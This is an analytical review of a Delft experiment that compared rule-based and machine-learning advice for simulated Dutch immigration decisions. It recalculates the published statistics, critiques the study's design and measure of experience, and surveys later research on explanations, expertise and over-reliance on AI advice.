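# Marijn Janssen's experiment on explainable AI and decision-makers' experience in government

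## What the experiment asked and how it was run

Governments use algorithms to help process tax returns, permits, social benefits and applications from immigrants. Often the software only recommends a decision and an official makes it, partly so that a person can catch the software's mistakes. This works only if officials notice when a recommendation is wrong. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* by having people decide Dutch immigration cases without algorithmic advice, with advice from written rules, and with advice from machine learning. Half of the advice was wrong. The researchers counted how many cases people still got right, and examined whether people did better when they could see the reasoning behind a recommendation or had experience with the immigration procedure.

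Marijn Janssen is a professor of ICT and governance at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Three of his co-authors, Martijn Hartog, Ricardo Matheus and Aaron Yi Ding, also worked at Delft, and Hartog also managed projects for the Dutch government. The fifth author, George Kuk, was a professor at Nottingham Business School in England. Janssen and colleagues published the article online in the journal *Social Science Computer Review* on 28 December 2020, and it appeared in print in April 2022. They had no outside funding. Students helped build the prototypes and collect the data.

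### Business rules, machine learning and explainable AI

Suppose that a highly skilled migrant applies for a Dutch residence permit. The Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND), the Dutch agency that decides on residence and asylum, requires such applicants to earn a minimum salary. According to the IND's *Fees and required amounts for 2026 known*, the minimum for 2026 is €5,942 gross a month for people aged 30 and over, and €4,357 for younger people. (The experiment is older than these amounts, which serve here only as an illustration.)

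Business rules are if-then rules that people write to codify law or policy. One rule for this permit could be "if the applicant is 30 or older and earns less than €5,942 a month, reject the application." An official who is advised to reject an application can read the rule, compare it with the file, and discover that the applicant is 29 or that somebody mistyped the salary. Business rules descend from expert systems, an older kind of program that imitates a specialist's reasoning.

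Readable rules can still be wrong. Janssen and colleagues point out that legislators write in abstract terms, so somebody has to interpret the law before turning it into rules, and may interpret it differently than the legislator intended. Rules can also omit exceptions. For example, the IND has a reduced salary criterion of €3,122 for some highly skilled migrants, and a system without it would recommend rejecting people who qualify. Rules also become harder to maintain and understand as they multiply.

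Machine learning is software that infers patterns from past cases. For the same permit, developers would supply a large number of old files, each with the applicant's age, salary and occupation and the decision that followed, and the software would work out which combinations usually went with approval. For a new applicant, it might recommend "reject" with 85 per cent certainty. In the experiment, people got a recommendation and certainty estimate of this kind, without reasons. An official cannot tell from such a screen whether the salary, the occupation or some accident in the old files produced the advice. Prejudice, errors and outdated policy in past decisions can carry over into new recommendations. For example, the authorities regularly adjust the salary minimum, so software that learned from earlier years' files would have learned from amounts that no longer apply.

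Explainable AI is AI whose recommendations a person can understand. Janssen and colleagues borrow the researcher Tim Miller's distinction between explainability, which is how well a person could understand a decision in its context, and explanation, which is explicitly explaining the decision to someone. They studied explainability, using business rules as the explainable system and machine learning as the opaque one. With business rules, people could look up the rules behind a recommendation and trace how it came about.

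This use of the term is broader than some others. The IND describes its fixed-rule algorithms as "not AI" because they do not learn or adapt. When Janssen and colleagues write that explainable AI helped people, they mean a set of written rules, not a machine-learning model with an explanation attached.

### Why the IND served as the model

The researchers wanted an organisation that already automated part of its decision-making. The IND had experimented with this for a long time, and much about its procedures was public. Asylum and residence decisions also suited the question because they are sensitive, rarely straightforward, and often need human judgement.

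Janssen and colleagues date the IND's automated system to 2010. They do not name it, but the date fits INDiGO, an information system that included a rule engine. INDiGO was introduced more gradually than their phrase "in operation" suggests. According to KPMG's *Audit INDiGO* (2011), commissioned by the Dutch interior ministry, only the first part, the digital case file, went into use in early 2010, and unpredictable outages later that year slowed the staff's work.

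There was also a practical reason to compare these two techniques. The IND and several Dutch municipalities used business rules and, with the rise of machine learning, were wondering whether to replace them. A direct comparison on similar cases would give them some evidence for that decision.

As of 2026, the IND says that it uses AI only for support tasks, such as recognising documents and answering visitors' questions on its website, and that its staff always decide on applications. It dates its limited tests of two AI assistants, Robin and ChatIND, to the summer of 2026. However, Joop's *IND gebruikt in het geniep AI-systemen bij behandeling asielaanvragen*, a September 2026 summary of reporting by the newspaper NRC, states that the agency had by then been using them in asylum work for about nine months.

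### The cases and the planted errors

The researchers first wrote asylum requests and residence-permit applications that were as realistic as possible. They listed the attributes that influence such decisions: country of origin, age, gender, profession, income, reason for coming to the Netherlands, political convictions and, where relevant, religion. They kept only cases in which nobody contested the decision, so that each had a correct answer. A participant's decision to grant or deny the permit counted as correct if it followed the legislation.

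This makes the scoring clear-cut, but it also means the experiment has no contested cases, where officials most need judgement.

Janssen and colleagues then analysed the rules the IND used and supplied them as input for both kinds of algorithm. They derived business rules from the cases and trained a machine-learning system by supervised learning, in which software learns from examples labelled with the right answer. They do not name the specific learning method or say how many training examples they used.

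The researchers then made sure that both systems would make mistakes. They wrote exceptions and ambiguous wording into the case descriptions. The business rules failed on these because they did not cover every exception and could not interpret ambiguous phrases. The researchers also included some rules that were inappropriate in the context and produced the wrong result. The machine-learning system was trained on some incorrect, skewed data and could not always distinguish cases with subtle differences. Some cases depended on circumstances that the algorithm did not take into account. The researchers also entered wrong input data, which caused further mistakes, some obvious and some complex. The errors included recommendations to grant permits that should be denied under the law and to deny permits that should be granted.

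Half of all recommendations were wrong, and business rules and machine learning produced the same number of wrong ones. Each case had only two possible answers, so the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. The participants did not know this because the researchers had not told them beforehand how often the algorithms would be correct.

Even with equal numbers of errors, the mistakes made by the rules and by the model may not have been equally hard to spot, because a rule that overlooks an exception goes wrong differently from a model that has learned from bad data. Janssen and colleagues do not report matching the two sets of mistakes for difficulty.

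### What participants saw and did

The experiment took place online. A student invited the participants and gave them instructions. Before the first case, they could read the applicable legislation and some background on how the algorithms worked. Each participant then received 30 different cases, simple and difficult, in random order.

What appeared on the screen depended on the kind of support:

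- In the unaided condition, participants saw the information about the case and an explanation of how to decide it.
- With business rules, they saw a single recommendation, and could look at the rules and the input data behind it.
- With machine learning, they saw a recommendation and an estimate of its certainty. They could examine the case themselves to check it, but had no rules to look up.

For every case, participants had to choose between granting and rejecting. They could not ask for more information, pass the file to a colleague or put it aside. The researchers gave no feedback during the session, so nobody could learn from the outcomes that the advice was unreliable. Some participants still thought they had improved during the session, but the researchers did not test this. Making all the decisions took between 20 and 75 minutes.

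Janssen and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the experiment was too simple and set people up to fail. They reply that the conditions may not hold in practice but give a good indication of what could happen under time pressure. That is a fair defence of the forced choice but a less convincing one of the error rate, since an agency would presumably notice if its system was wrong in half of all cases and switch it off. The design is better for testing whether people can spot bad advice than for estimating how many mistakes an office with a reasonably accurate system would make.

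### Who took part

Although the experiment concerns public servants, few took part because the researchers could not recruit enough decision-makers at the IND for statistically significant results. They instead recruited students from master's programmes that prepare people for work in government. These programmes cover statistics, management, policy-making and the use of evidence in decisions. Most of the students were aged 22 to 30, and four were older. About a quarter reported some earlier experience in public administration.

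The experiment compared experienced and inexperienced participants by whether they had applied for a Dutch visa or residence permit themselves, not by that earlier work. In practice, the experienced participants were the international students.

The researchers also ran the experiment with a few civil servants from a large administrative organisation. They saw no reason to think the civil servants' results differed from the students', but could not show this statistically. With so few civil servants, they could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

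Several people quit the experiment because it took too long, and some quit because they disliked having to grant or reject every application with no option to investigate further. Janssen and colleagues do not report how many quit or which kind of support they had at the time. Those who finished may well have been more patient, in which case the scores would be somewhat better than if everyone had finished.

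It is unclear how many people finished the experiment. The researchers' overview of the set-up has six cells, one for each combination of support and experience, with 30 participants in each and 180 in total. Read literally, the overview means that 180 people each decided 30 cases with one kind of support. But the researchers also write that they continued until they had "30 experienced and nonexperienced participants in total". This sounds more like 30 of each, or 60 people, who each worked under all three conditions and so appear three times in the overview. The researchers' description of the sessions, in which a case came with no support, with machine learning or with business rules, also suggests that each person worked under all three.

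The timing, however, suggests that each person decided 30 cases in total rather than 30 under each condition. Thirty cases in 20 to 75 minutes works out at between 40 seconds and two and a half minutes per case. If each of 60 people had decided 30 cases under each condition, or 90 in all, the fastest would have spent about 13 seconds on each, which is very little for an asylum request. These are calculations from the published figures; Janssen and colleagues did not measure time per decision.

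If each person gave three scores, those scores would tend to resemble each other, and the analysis would have to allow for that. The published analysis treats all 180 scores as independent. A person who saw the same case a second time, with different support, might also remember their first answer, which could affect the second score.

### The hypotheses and the scores

Janssen and colleagues set out to test four hypotheses:

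1. The use of algorithms results in more correct decisions.
2. The type of algorithm influences the outcome of decisions in the same cases.
3. Transparent algorithms result in more correct decisions.
4. Experienced people make more correct decisions than inexperienced people.

They expected algorithms to help because better information should lead to better decisions. They expected transparency to help because people who cannot see the logic of a recommendation should find it harder to scrutinise, and so overlook more of its mistakes. They also expected experience to help, because someone who already knows the domain should be better at recognising advice that does not fit the case.

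The experiment used only two algorithms, business rules and machine learning, so the same comparison tests both the hypothesis about algorithm type and the one about transparency. If people do better with the rules, both hypotheses count as confirmed. In effect, the experiment tested three separate ideas.

The table gives the mean number of correct decisions out of 30, as Janssen and colleagues report them.

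| Participants | Unaided | Machine learning | Business rules | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 | 22.89 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 | 26.21 |
| Both groups | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 | 24.55 |

People decided about 77 per cent of the cases correctly without advice, 82 per cent with machine learning and 86 per cent with business rules (percentages calculated from the table). The order was the same in both groups, and the experienced participants scored higher under every condition. Few people had perfect or near-perfect scores, and most of those who came close were in the experienced group. There was no case that most participants got wrong.

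Janssen and colleagues considered all four hypotheses confirmed because they found statistically significant differences between the kinds of support and between the experienced and inexperienced groups.

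## Explainable advice: written rules compared with machine learning

On average, people decided 25.80 of the 30 cases correctly with business rules and 24.65 with machine learning. Janssen and colleagues attribute the difference to explainability, arguing that people detect mistakes more easily when they can see the reasoning behind a recommendation.

The researchers conclude that organisations with business rules "should be reluctant to move to ML [machine learning] systems", because the switch might reduce explainability without improving decisions. They advise agencies to choose an algorithm by analysing the problem and the public values involved, not by following the fashion for machine learning. They do not reject machine learning altogether, and think a combination of algorithms would probably do better than any single one.

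This advice holds only if people did better with the rules and explainability was the reason. The published numbers give some support for a difference between the two systems, but the design of the experiment cannot show that explainability caused it.

### Recalculating the analysis of variance

Janssen and colleagues tested their results with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with how much individual scores vary within each group. The ratio between the two is called F. If the kind of support made no difference, F would be around 1. The larger F is, the harder it is to attribute the result to chance.

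The article gives an F of 421.42 for experience and 86.42 for the kind of support. These are very high for averages that lie only a few points apart, and they come from an unusual choice of denominator. Normally, researchers would divide by the variation within the groups, which was 8.33 here. The reported values fit a division by about 1.18 instead. That number is the interaction mean square, a measure of how much the effect of support differed between experienced and inexperienced participants. The reported p values, 0.002 and 0.011, fit the same division. (A p value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.)

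Dividing by the interaction makes sense when the conditions are a random sample from a larger set to which the researchers want to generalise. Janssen and colleagues chose their three kinds of support deliberately, so the within-group figure is the appropriate divisor. This gives an F of about 59.6 for experience (496.67 ÷ 8.33) and 12.2 for support (101.85 ÷ 8.33).

The effects of support and experience are both still clearly significant with the within-group figure, rather than the interaction, as the denominator. The p value for support falls from 0.011 to about 0.00001, because the within-group figure draws on far more data.

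These recalculations, like those that follow, use only the published tables and treat all 180 scores as independent. That would be wrong if the same 60 people worked under all three conditions. Janssen and colleagues write that the high F value suggests the samples are independent, but F cannot show this because independence depends on how the researchers collected the scores.

### Did people do better with rules than with machine learning?

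An F of 12.2 means at least two of the three kinds of support probably differ, but it doesn't show which. The article includes no separate test of rules against machine learning, although two of the four hypotheses depend on that comparison.

The published figures are enough to run a t test. The two averages differ by 1.15 correct decisions, and each comes from 60 scores. The standard error of the difference, which measures its uncertainty, is the square root of 8.33 × (1/60 + 1/60), or about 0.53. Dividing 1.15 by the unrounded standard error gives a t value of 2.18 and a p value of about 0.03.

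That would count as significant if it were the only comparison. Three kinds of support give three pairs to compare, and each comparison adds another chance of finding a difference that arose by chance. Tukey's correction, a standard way to allow for this, raises the p value to about 0.08. The table shows the same calculation for all three pairs.

| Comparison | Difference in correct decisions | t | p, uncorrected | p, Tukey |
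|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules and unaided | 2.60 | 4.93 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Machine learning and unaided | 1.45 | 2.75 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Business rules and machine learning | 1.15 | 2.18 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Both kinds of advice worked better than no advice, even after the correction. The comparison between the two kinds, on which the recommendations to governments depend, is the weakest of the three.

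The result could be read more generously. Janssen and colleagues predicted that people would do better with the rules, and some statisticians would not correct a planned comparison. The unaided scores also varied more than the others, which inflates the standard error. Using only the variation among people who received advice gives a p of about 0.02 before the correction and 0.04 after it. If each person worked under all three conditions, comparing each person's scores across conditions might make the difference clearer, but that would require the individual scores.

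The rules probably had an advantage, but its size is very uncertain. The uncorrected 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.2 extra correct decisions out of 30.

Janssen and colleagues also argue that business rules are best for consistent decisions, because scores varied least with them. The variance was 15.69 in the unaided condition, 9.04 with machine learning and 8.30 with business rules. The last two are too close to support a ranking. The variances also measure how much people's total scores differed, not whether people decided a given case the same way. Two people can each get 25 cases right but get a different five wrong.

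### What else differed between the two conditions

The algorithm, the screen and the mistakes people had to catch all changed along with the explanation, so even if people did better with the rules, being able to read them may not be the reason.

The machine-learning advice came with a certainty estimate, given as a percentage. A high percentage could have persuaded people to accept a wrong recommendation, and a low one could have warned them. Janssen and colleagues do not report whether the estimates were lower when the advice was wrong.

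With business rules, people could also look at the input data behind the recommendation. This matters because the researchers had planted some of the mistakes by entering wrong data, and someone who notices a wrong salary can reject the advice without understanding the rules. The article does not mention a similar view for machine learning, only that people could examine the case itself.

The two sets of mistakes may also have differed in difficulty. A clean test would give two groups the same recommendations on the same cases from the same system, but show only one group the reasons. For example, the researchers could have hidden the rules from half of the people who received rule-based advice. Any difference between the halves would then come from seeing the rules.

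Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that they presented both systems in a simplified way. They think a better interface could help people interpret the advice, for instance by highlighting possible flaws in the data. They also tested only two algorithms, and expect the type of business rules and the type of machine learning to matter too.

Some of their conclusions still go further than the data. They write that the experiment shows how work on business rules can create more fairness, transparency and accountability. Later they say that they studied only the correctness of decisions, and that the effects on trust and on these three qualities need further research.

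The advice against replacing rules has another weakness. The researchers made both systems wrong half the time, so an agency considering a switch can't learn from the experiment which system would make fewer mistakes on its own cases. The rules had an advantage of just under 4 percentage points, and a machine-learning system that was right much more often than the rules could make up for that. One that was wrong more often would make the switch even less attractive.

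### Experiments that vary only the explanation

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports a cleaner test from about the same time. The researchers asked 300 people to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some got no AI prediction, some got only the prediction, and some got the prediction with if-then rules explaining it. On the income task, people did better with AI than without it, but adding the rules made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the three conditions differed significantly. The researchers point out that without the prediction-only group, they could have wrongly concluded that explainable AI improves decisions. The immigration experiment has no comparable group for its business rules.

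More recent experiments use newer systems and measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, which a total score combines. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. The advice was right for 12 of them, according to three independent car experts. Half of the participants also received a short written explanation from the model.

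People with an explanation accepted correct advice in 74.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.9 per cent for people without one. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases, compared with 40.0 per cent for people without an explanation, a difference well within chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

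Following the AI more often pays off when it is right three times out of four. It pays off much less when the advice is no better than a coin toss, as in the immigration experiment. If people had accepted and rejected advice at the same rates but only half of it had been right, the gain would have shrunk from about 3 percentage points to about 1. (This calculation uses the published rates. People might behave differently with a worse system.)

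In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) set the accuracy of their AI at 50 per cent. They asked 200 people to decide whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People first made their own judgement and could change it after seeing the AI's. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how much features of the car had contributed to the recommendation. The other 98 saw no explanation. Over the twelve cars, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

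People who found the AI more transparent switched more often in both directions. Matschak and colleagues argue that transparency can make people trust the AI's competence and hold it responsible for the outcome, so they follow its wrong recommendations. But after accounting for trust and responsibility, they found that people who saw the AI as transparent adopted fewer wrong recommendations.

However, the researchers randomised only the explanation, not how transparent people found the AI. People inclined to trust AI may also be inclined to call it transparent. The explanation correlated only weakly with switching to right answers (0.039) and to wrong ones (0.105). With 200 people, a correlation would need to be about 0.14 to be significant, so the experiment does not establish that showing explanations helped or harmed decisions.

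Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested what happens when people can also check the evidence. They showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict and two source documents that people could open. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Participants could use the verdict or do more research, an option that people in the immigration experiment did not have.

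The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. When the verdict was wrong, people used it 39.5 per cent of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1 per cent with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5 per cent with neither. Across all conditions, people named the documents most often as a basis for their decisions. But 55 to 57 per cent of those who got an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83 per cent of those who did not get one. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation often seemed sufficient. Relying on it saves time when it is sound, but could lead people to skip the check that would expose a mistake.

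Two other experiments had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but the explanation that followed only made them more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on AI predictions without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

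*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Felix Haag, 2026) comb，ines the results of a broader set of earlier experiments and fits this pattern. People did better with explainable AI than with no support, but adding explanations to AI advice helped little. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias.

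These findings make it less likely that explanation accounts for the whole advantage of the business rules, but they do not rule it out. The recent experiments tested explanations written by a language model or calculated by software to approximate a model's behaviour. A business rule is the instruction that produced the recommendation, and an official can compare it with the law. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed to expose mistakes because the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice and added no evidence about the car. A rule with a salary threshold gives an official something definite to check. A test comparing decisions made with the rules visible and hidden would show whether this helps people catch more mistakes.

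### When the facts or norms are in dispute

Janssen later argued that some decisions remain contested however well an agency explains them. Hans de Bruijn, Martijn Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, discuss explanations to the general public, while the experiment concerned the person who makes the decision. They start from what they call wicked problems, in which the facts are ambiguous and people disagree about the moral criteria for a solution. Such a problem has no single right answer, so an explanation cannot show that the algorithm's answer is the right one.

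One of their examples is a British system that sorted visa applications by how much scrutiny they needed. Critics feared that it would give white applicants faster decisions. An official might explain why one application went into a particular group, but people could accept that explanation and still object to the overall pattern. People can also dispute the explanation itself, because whoever simplifies an algorithm for the public has to choose what to leave out.

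De Bruijn and colleagues expect the most distrust where decisions have a high impact and the issue is politicised, and they name immigration as an issue that divides the public. They consider easily explained rule-based systems sufficient for decisions with little impact and little political conflict. They add that traditional rules are often unsuitable or hard to use for wicked problems, which is one reason organisations turn to other algorithms. These points complicate the earlier advice to keep business rules, because residence and asylum decisions can change a person's life and are politically sensitive.

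The experiment cannot resolve this, because the researchers excluded contested cases. Suppose a rule requires an official to reject an asylum request if the applicant's account is not credible. The official can understand the rule perfectly and still not know whether to believe the applicant.

De Bruijn and colleagues propose seven strategies to use alongside explainable AI or in place of it. One is to make officials justify the decision itself, which gives them a reason to scrutinise the algorithm's advice. Another is to run competing algorithms trained on independently collected data and let a person take over when the algorithms disagree. For migration, they suggest having professionals and an algorithm assess the same cases separately, then examining where their judgements differ. They have not tested these strategies in practice.

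## Experience: who had it and what difference it made

The experienced participants decided 26.21 of the 30 cases correctly on average, and the inexperienced participants 22.89. This gap of about 3.3 decisions is larger than the improvement from either kind of advice. Janssen and colleagues conclude that experience and education matter when people work with algorithms, and they advise governments to train decision-makers. But the experienced participants were international students who had applied for a Dutch visa, and applying for a visa is different from deciding applications or knowing how algorithms go wrong.

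### What counted as experience

Someone who has applied for a residence permit knows which documents the IND wants and what the procedure is like for an applicant. An official who decides applications knows the law and its exceptions, and has seen enough files to notice when one is unusual. Someone who understands algorithms may know nothing about immigration, but would suspect that a rule might lack an exception or that a model could be wrong even when its certainty score is high.

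Janssen and colleagues wanted to measure familiarity with the domain, because earlier research had found that people decide better when they understand a problem and how its parts relate. Having applied for a visa is a loose measure of that familiarity. A student who got a study permit has been through one procedure once, and may know little about asylum. Students from other EU countries need neither a visa nor a permit to study in the Netherlands, so any in the international group would have lacked even that experience. The article does not give the students' nationalities.

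The article has "Decision-Makers' Experience" in its title, and its advice on training concerns people's ability to find an algorithm's mistakes, but the experiment measured neither experience of deciding cases nor knowledge of algorithms. Some of the students had worked in public administration, which is closer to what the title describes, but the researchers did not compare their scores with those of the other students.

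Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, recommend that researchers report knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI separately, because each affects how people use advice. They also recommend objective indicators, such as a person's role, years of experience or certificates, since most studies rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Having applied for a visa is an objective indicator, but not of a person's ability to decide other people's applications.

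### The gap before any advice

Without an algorithm, experienced participants got 25.20 cases right and inexperienced participants got 21.20. That gap of 4.0 cases compares with 3.0 when participants had machine learning and 2.9 when they had business rules.

Janssen and colleagues write that experienced people "were better at detecting wrong decisions made by algorithms". The scores do not establish this, because people who are better at deciding cases on their own will probably also score higher with advice, even if they have no particular talent for spotting an algorithm's mistakes. To measure that talent, the researchers would have had to report how often each group accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice.

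The cause of the original gap is also unclear. Janssen and colleagues call their study a quasi-experiment, meaning they compared groups they had not formed by random assignment. This was unavoidable because nobody can randomly assign people to have migrated, but the groups may have differed in much more than visa history. International students have chosen to study abroad and gained admission to a foreign university, so they may have been more motivated or had better grades. They may also have known more about the countries in the asylum cases, or read the legislation more carefully because the subject mattered to them.

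The comparison is harder to interpret because the original screens were in Dutch, which should have been a disadvantage for most international students. Either those who took part read Dutch unusually well, which would make them a select group, or they did better despite the language. The article does not describe their language skills.

Former applicants might also have been more inclined to grant permits, which would have made them more accurate on applications that should be granted but less accurate on the rest. Janssen and colleagues report only the total number of correct decisions, so readers cannot check whether the groups made different kinds of mistakes.

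### Did experience make explainable advice more useful?

Janssen and colleagues say their findings suggest that explainable AI "combined with experience" helps people detect incorrect advice. They call this combination the most important factor in making correct decisions with algorithmic support.

The claim could mean that explainability and experience each help, so people with both do best. It could also mean that experience makes explainable advice more useful, for instance because a former applicant can see what is wrong with a rule that a newcomer would accept. That would be an interaction effect, and experienced participants should then have gained more from the rules than inexperienced ones.

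The table gives the gains in correct decisions, calculated from the published averages.

| Comparison | Gain for inexperienced | Gain for experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Business rules over unaided | 3.13 | 2.07 |
| Machine learning over unaided | 1.93 | 0.97 |
| Business rules over machine learning | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The experienced participants gained less from the rules. The two groups hardly differ in the last row, which is the most relevant to explainability because it compares readable advice with opaque advice.

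The researchers' test for an interaction was not significant (F = 0.14, p = 0.868). These values do not quite fit the published averages. Recalculating from the averages gives an F of about 0.62 and a p value of about 0.54, which is also far from significant.

The test for an interaction was not significant, but it could easily have missed an interaction of one decision in either direction. With 30 scores in each cell, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the last row runs from experienced participants gaining about 2.2 decisions less than inexperienced ones to gaining about 2.0 more.

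Experienced participants also had less room to improve. Without advice they made 4.8 mistakes on average, compared with 8.8 for inexperienced participants. Business rules removed 43 per cent of the mistakes in the experienced group and 36 per cent in the inexperienced group. Measured this way, experienced participants benefited more, which is the strongest evidence for a special benefit from combining experience with business rules. However, the difference is small, and it disappears if one counts decisions instead of percentages.

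The simpler meaning of the claim fits the data well. Experienced participants with business rules averaged 27.27 correct decisions, or 91 per cent, the highest of any group. Inexperienced participants with business rules averaged 24.33, fewer than experienced participants with no advice. An agency choosing between experienced people and business rules would have done better with the experienced people, at least on these cases.

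### Professionals and wrong advice

The visa measure could not show the effect of relevant professional experience, but studies of people who have it can. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, experts tended to under-rely on advice, rejecting it when it was right, while novices tended to over-rely on it, accepting it when it was wrong.

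Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *AI Knows Best?*, a study of 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising specific effort instead of writing "good job". Each person judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with it. One condition showed only the AI's answer, and the other three added written reasons, highlighted words or both. The AI was right in 80 per cent of cases.

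Everybody also judged the same kinds of items without AI, so the researchers could see how many mistakes people made unaided. The table gives the percentage of wrong judgements.

| Items and support | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, answer hidden | 51.6 | 53.6 |
| AI wrong, answer shown | 66.0 | 75.5 |
| AI right, answer hidden | 25.1 | 22.3 |
| AI right, answer shown | 20.6 | 13.4 |

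The items that the AI got wrong were hard for people too. Tutors misjudged about two-thirds of them after wrong advice, but they also misjudged about half in the baseline, so the advice explains only part of their errors. Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points and the online workers' by 22. Right advice lowered the tutors' error rate by 4.5 points and the online workers' by 9.

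The tutors therefore followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. This made them less accurate because the AI was usually right, and across all conditions the online workers were slightly more accurate (74.7 per cent against 71.2). If the AI had been right only half the time, as in the immigration experiment, the same error rates would have lowered accuracy by about 5 points for tutors and 6.5 for online workers (calculated from the published rates).

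However, without AI the tutors did no better than the online workers, so their training had not given them an advantage at this task. They were also 17 years younger on average. Their caution may have come more from confidence in their own judgement than from an ability to recognise bad advice.

In a Dutch experiment closer to government work, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay users. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose where to send a patrol. They then saw an AI's choice and made a final decision. Some saw no explanation of it, while others saw one in text, pictures or both. The AI was wrong in half of the rounds.

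The officers chose correctly in about four rounds out of eight and the lay users in about three. No type of explanation helped either group to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Officers who saw text and pictures together trusted the AI more but did not decide better. Mehrotra and colleagues judged from the participants' written answers that 75 per cent of the officers had approached the advice analytically, while 42 per cent of the lay users had mostly followed it.

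The 12 officers were spread over four conditions, so there were about three for each type of explanation, far too few to show whether explanations help experts more than lay people. The officers also rated their knowledge of AI higher than the lay people did, so even a clear difference between the groups might not have come from police work. The researchers had to decide which location counted as correct in each round, because nobody can know where a patrol would have done the most good.

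In a sharper comparison from radiology, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Without AI, radiologists at all three levels of experience rated 60 to 63 per cent of these spots as certainly harmless. When the AI marked the spots, the figure fell to 23 per cent for beginners and 47 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, but stayed at 63 per cent for the most experienced.

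If experience protects people from wrong advice, the groups should start level and separate when the advice is bad, as they did in Kim and colleagues' study. In the immigration experiment, the groups already differed and the gap did not widen. But Kim and colleagues had only three radiologists at each level, and a larger study found that experience protected people less completely. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

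Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested whether the effect of experience depended on whether the AI was right, a test that any claim about experience and bad advice needs. They asked 21 clinicians to diagnose children from written records, sometimes with AI support. When the AI was wrong, clinicians still in training got no cases right and fully trained clinicians got 67 per cent right. When it was right, the trainees got 69 per cent right and the trained clinicians 56 per cent. The interaction was significant (p = 0.031), but the published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved wrong advice, so a few different answers could have changed the result.

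### What the experiment implies for training

Janssen and colleagues write that once a system is in place, training decision-makers is "key to their ability to find mistakes". The advice is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no group received more training than another. Applying for a visa is not training, and an agency cannot give its staff the experience of migrating.

There is some evidence that people who know more about AI use its advice more carefully. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point, where AI is part of the teaching, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0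 per cent.

The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The public changed theirs about equally often in both situations. In the immigration experiment, participants had no such information about the algorithms' reliability.

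Again, the researchers did not assign the groups at random. The cadets were already better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct against 52), and they took part in 2025, three years after the public. They remained less likely to follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which makes it harder to attribute the cadets' caution to the AI teaching. The cadets were also no better at accepting correct advice, which they rejected about as often as the public did (44 per cent against 45).

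The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions two proposals an immigration agency could try: teaching staff to use AI effectively, and "reliance drills", which monitor whether they depend on it too much. To test such training, an agency could give it to a randomly chosen half of its officials and then mix known errors into the advice both halves receive on test cases. It would need to count both the wrong recommendations officials accept and the right ones they reject, because training that only made officials suspicious would reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second.

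## Automation bias: did participants follow wrong advice?

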